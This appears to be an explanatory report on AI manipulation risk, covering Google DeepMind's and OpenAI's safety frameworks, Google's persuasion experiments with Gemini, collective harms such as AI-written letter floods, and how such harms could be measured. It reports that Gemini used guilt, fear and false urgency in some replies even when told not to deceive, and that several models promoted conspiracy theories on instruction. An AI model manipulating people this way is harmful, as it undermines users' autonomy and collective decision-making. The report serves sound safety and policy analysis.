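Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it. This must also result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and does not define "severe" numerically.

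Several steps follow from it:

1. Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, using an alert threshold slightly below the critical level.
2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, Google adds safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. It also writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
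4. An internal governance body has to accept the safety case before the release.

Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It doesn't recommend costlier protection, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it can take into account that rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, since one more persuasive chatbot may add little risk when many already exist. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them takes responsibility for the combined risk.

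For some other dangers, including biological weapons, Google also tracks a lower level, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, although most of the effects researchers have measured would fall at that level. A chatbot that shifted everyone's views by one point could decide a close vote without substantially changing anyone's beliefs.

The framework also treats manipulation as misuse by outsiders. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. The "white genocide" episode, which xAI blamed on an employee's unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions, gives reason to doubt this. A company's leaders could also slant their chatbot despite any internal threshold.

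### Google's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of shifting their view in one direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it the same goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

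Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to support a cause. The charities, funds and supplements were invented because causing real harm would have been unethical.

| Topic | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more views and won more petition signatures than the cards | Did about as well as the version told to manipulate |
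| Finance | Changed more choices than the cards and led more people to invest their bonus | Also beat the cards, but strengthened fewer existing preferences than the version told to manipulate |
| Health | Reversed more preferences than the cards | Strengthened fewer existing preferences than the cards |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. So a model that had been told not to deceive still used such tactics in about one reply in eleven. (Another AI model did the counting, and the researchers checked its judgement against human ratings.)

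Yet the extra manipulation did not change significantly more minds about policy. People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a filter that removed every manipulative phrase might leave most of the effect on political opinion intact.

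The control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a slanted chat with slanted reading and don't isolate the harm done by manipulation. Gemini's poor results on health may partly reflect unusually persuasive cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from other users. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems safe in one country may not be safe in another.

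King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says that Google will study audio, video and AI agents next. The experiments did not cover the use of a model to write material for influence campaigns, which is how most of the documented operations used AI. The researchers also accept that studying one person and one model at a time only partly addresses harm to groups.

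### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

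OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria, without going through them one by one. The definition of severity was probably the main obstacle, and it excludes most collective harm. A town that can no longer find out what its residents want cannot point to any deaths or financial loss. Persuasion's effects on opinion fade, which might also make it seem easy to remedy, but an election result stands even after opinions have changed back.

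OpenAI also argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would otherwise rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations have exposed real operations, but when ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead without its help.

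In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond but denied that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". He objected in particular that persuasion was no longer even a "research category". This is a good objection because OpenAI created the research categories for dangers that do not yet meet the five criteria, so failing the criteria can't explain why persuasion is missing from both lists.

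OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law. The framework lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentions election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

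Monitoring can help because a single post by an AI swarm can look harmless, and the manipulation shows only in the pattern across many accounts. However, monitoring begins after the harm has started, and OpenAI can watch only its own services.

### Rules for how models behave

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

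This rule requires more than honesty. A chatbot that gives a resident only one side's reasons does little for her ability to choose, even if those reasons are all true. But the rule applies to each user separately. A thousand residents could each understand the question better after talking to the same chatbot and still all make the same mistake.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance in difficult cases. Most questions about manipulation are difficult. The update also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. Knowing this should make the model more helpful, but the same kind of information helped o3 win in MindGames.

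Written rules also restrict manipulation only to the extent that training makes a model follow them. When researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, only GPT-5.2 usually resisted.

### A million acceptable letters

Some collective harms could occur even if every model followed its rules perfectly. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) imagine a public agency that receives a million coherent submissions about a proposed regulation. None of them breaks a developer's policy, so safety testing each one separately would reveal no problem. But at five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 40 people a year.

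Public consultations used to be manageable because writing a letter takes effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that people could overwhelm officials even without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent American election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. AI removes most of the remaining effort, and many agencies must by law process everything they receive.

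This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Suppose the town council has time to read 200 letters about the street, picked at random. If all 1,000 adults send one, each has a 20% chance of being read. If one resident has a chatbot write ten different letters, her chance of having at least one read rises to about 89%. Each resident therefore has a good reason to send more, but if everyone sends ten, each resident's chance falls to about 18%, slightly lower than when everyone sent one, and the council has 10,000 letters to store and sort.

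The council could respond by accepting one letter per verified resident, or by polling a random sample. Either seems better than any change to the chatbot. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in a related draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, that identity checks would not solve the whole problem. Officials often take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject, but anyone can send one with AI help. Losing that signal matters, though it was never fair to residents who cared a great deal but wrote badly.

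The council could also use AI to sort the letters, but then the sorting system would determine who gets heard, and any bias in it would affect every letter.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues divide these risks by their relation to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Floods of letters depend on cost and scale, so better-aligned models would not prevent them. Other risks come partly from alignment. Training a model to be agreeable can make it confirm what each user already thinks, and training it to avoid controversy can narrow the range of ideas all its users hear.

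### What a test for collective harm could measure

An ordinary persuasion test reports how far a model moves people. For a group, it also matters whether they all move the same way. If *dᵢ* is the change that a chatbot causes in user *i*'s view, a simple score for this is

*S* = |Σ*dᵢ*| / Σ|*dᵢ*|.

The score, *S*, is 1 if everyone moves in the same direction and 0 if the movements cancel out. Suppose one chatbot moves half of a town's residents up by five points and the other half down by five, while a second chatbot moves everyone up by one point. The first chatbot has five times the effect on each person, but its *S* is 0 and average opinion doesn't change. The second has an *S* of 1 and raises the average by one point.

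The score has three weaknesses. The first chatbot might be pushing supporters and opponents further apart, which would not show up in *S*, so a test would also have to measure how widely opinions are spread. A chatbot that corrected a common mistake would also score 1, so a score of 1 is not proof of steering. Finally, nobody can observe how one person's view would have changed without the chatbot, so researchers have to compare averages between groups. If individual changes typically vary by 20 points, they would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift. Google's experiments had about 1,100 people for each combination of topic and condition.

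Simulation would be much cheaper. The draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommends using it to find weaknesses in institutions before they cause harm. A developer could fill a simulated town with AI residents, add a slanted chatbot or a swarm, and see whether the majority fell silent. It could repeat this thousands of times without misleading anyone. But AI residents may not behave like real people. In Google's tests, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, and the naming games gave very different results depending on the model. Simulation is more trustworthy for questions that don't depend on human psychology, such as how many letters a council can process before its procedures break down.

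A long field experiment with real people would be the most convincing test, and the eight-week study of covert argument shows that researchers can run one. However, that study assigned individuals to different chatbots, and silence across a town is a collective effect. To measure it, researchers would have to assign whole towns, and residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between residents is 0.05, a town of 1,000 provides only as much information as 20 independent people. Detecting a one-point change would then require about 2,000 towns per group, rather than 39,000 independent people per group. Surveys beforehand would reduce the number of towns needed, but probably not enough to make the experiment affordable.

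Field experiments are also slow. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep pace. An eight-week trial might end after the model had been replaced. A test that could silence a town or change its vote would also cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

A developer could learn something about its influence on what people think by introducing a feature it already plans to release in some regions before others, and surveying people in both. Only the developer would hold the data, so outsiders would need access to it to check the result.

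### Would better theory of mind help the defence?

Developers could respond to manipulation by limiting how well their models understand people, but there is an argument for improving that understanding instead. An AI agent that deals with strangers has to notice when one of them is trying to exploit it, and current agents often fail to become more guarded as an attack goes on. Better theory of mind would help attackers too, but perhaps less, because the defender only has to recognise hostile intent, while the attacker has to keep up a deception and adapt it to each reply. An agent that recognised a scam could end the conversation and warn others.

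The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. When Slater and colleagues had models change what characters believed, every model did worse if the goal included a false belief, which suggests that deception is harder. AI can also persuade people while modelling them very little, so attackers may have less to gain from modelling them better. In De Weerd and colleagues' simulated trades, theory of mind helped most when the other side lacked it. But none of these studies tested a manipulator against a defender trying to detect it.

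How much recognition helps would depend on what agents do after they spot an attempt. If agents spot 90% of attempts and an attacker tries ten agents in turn, one attempt succeeds on average. If the first agent to spot the attacker warns the rest, and they refuse all contact, the average falls to about 0.11. An attacker who can return under a new name avoids most of this protection, and AI swarms consist of accounts with false names.

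People are harder to protect than software agents because they can know about an attempt to influence them and still be influenced. Warning users that a writing assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their views. The argument also assumes that the manipulator is an outsider and that the defending system is on the user's side. If the company behind the town's most popular chatbot slants its answers, the system best placed to detect the slant is that same chatbot.
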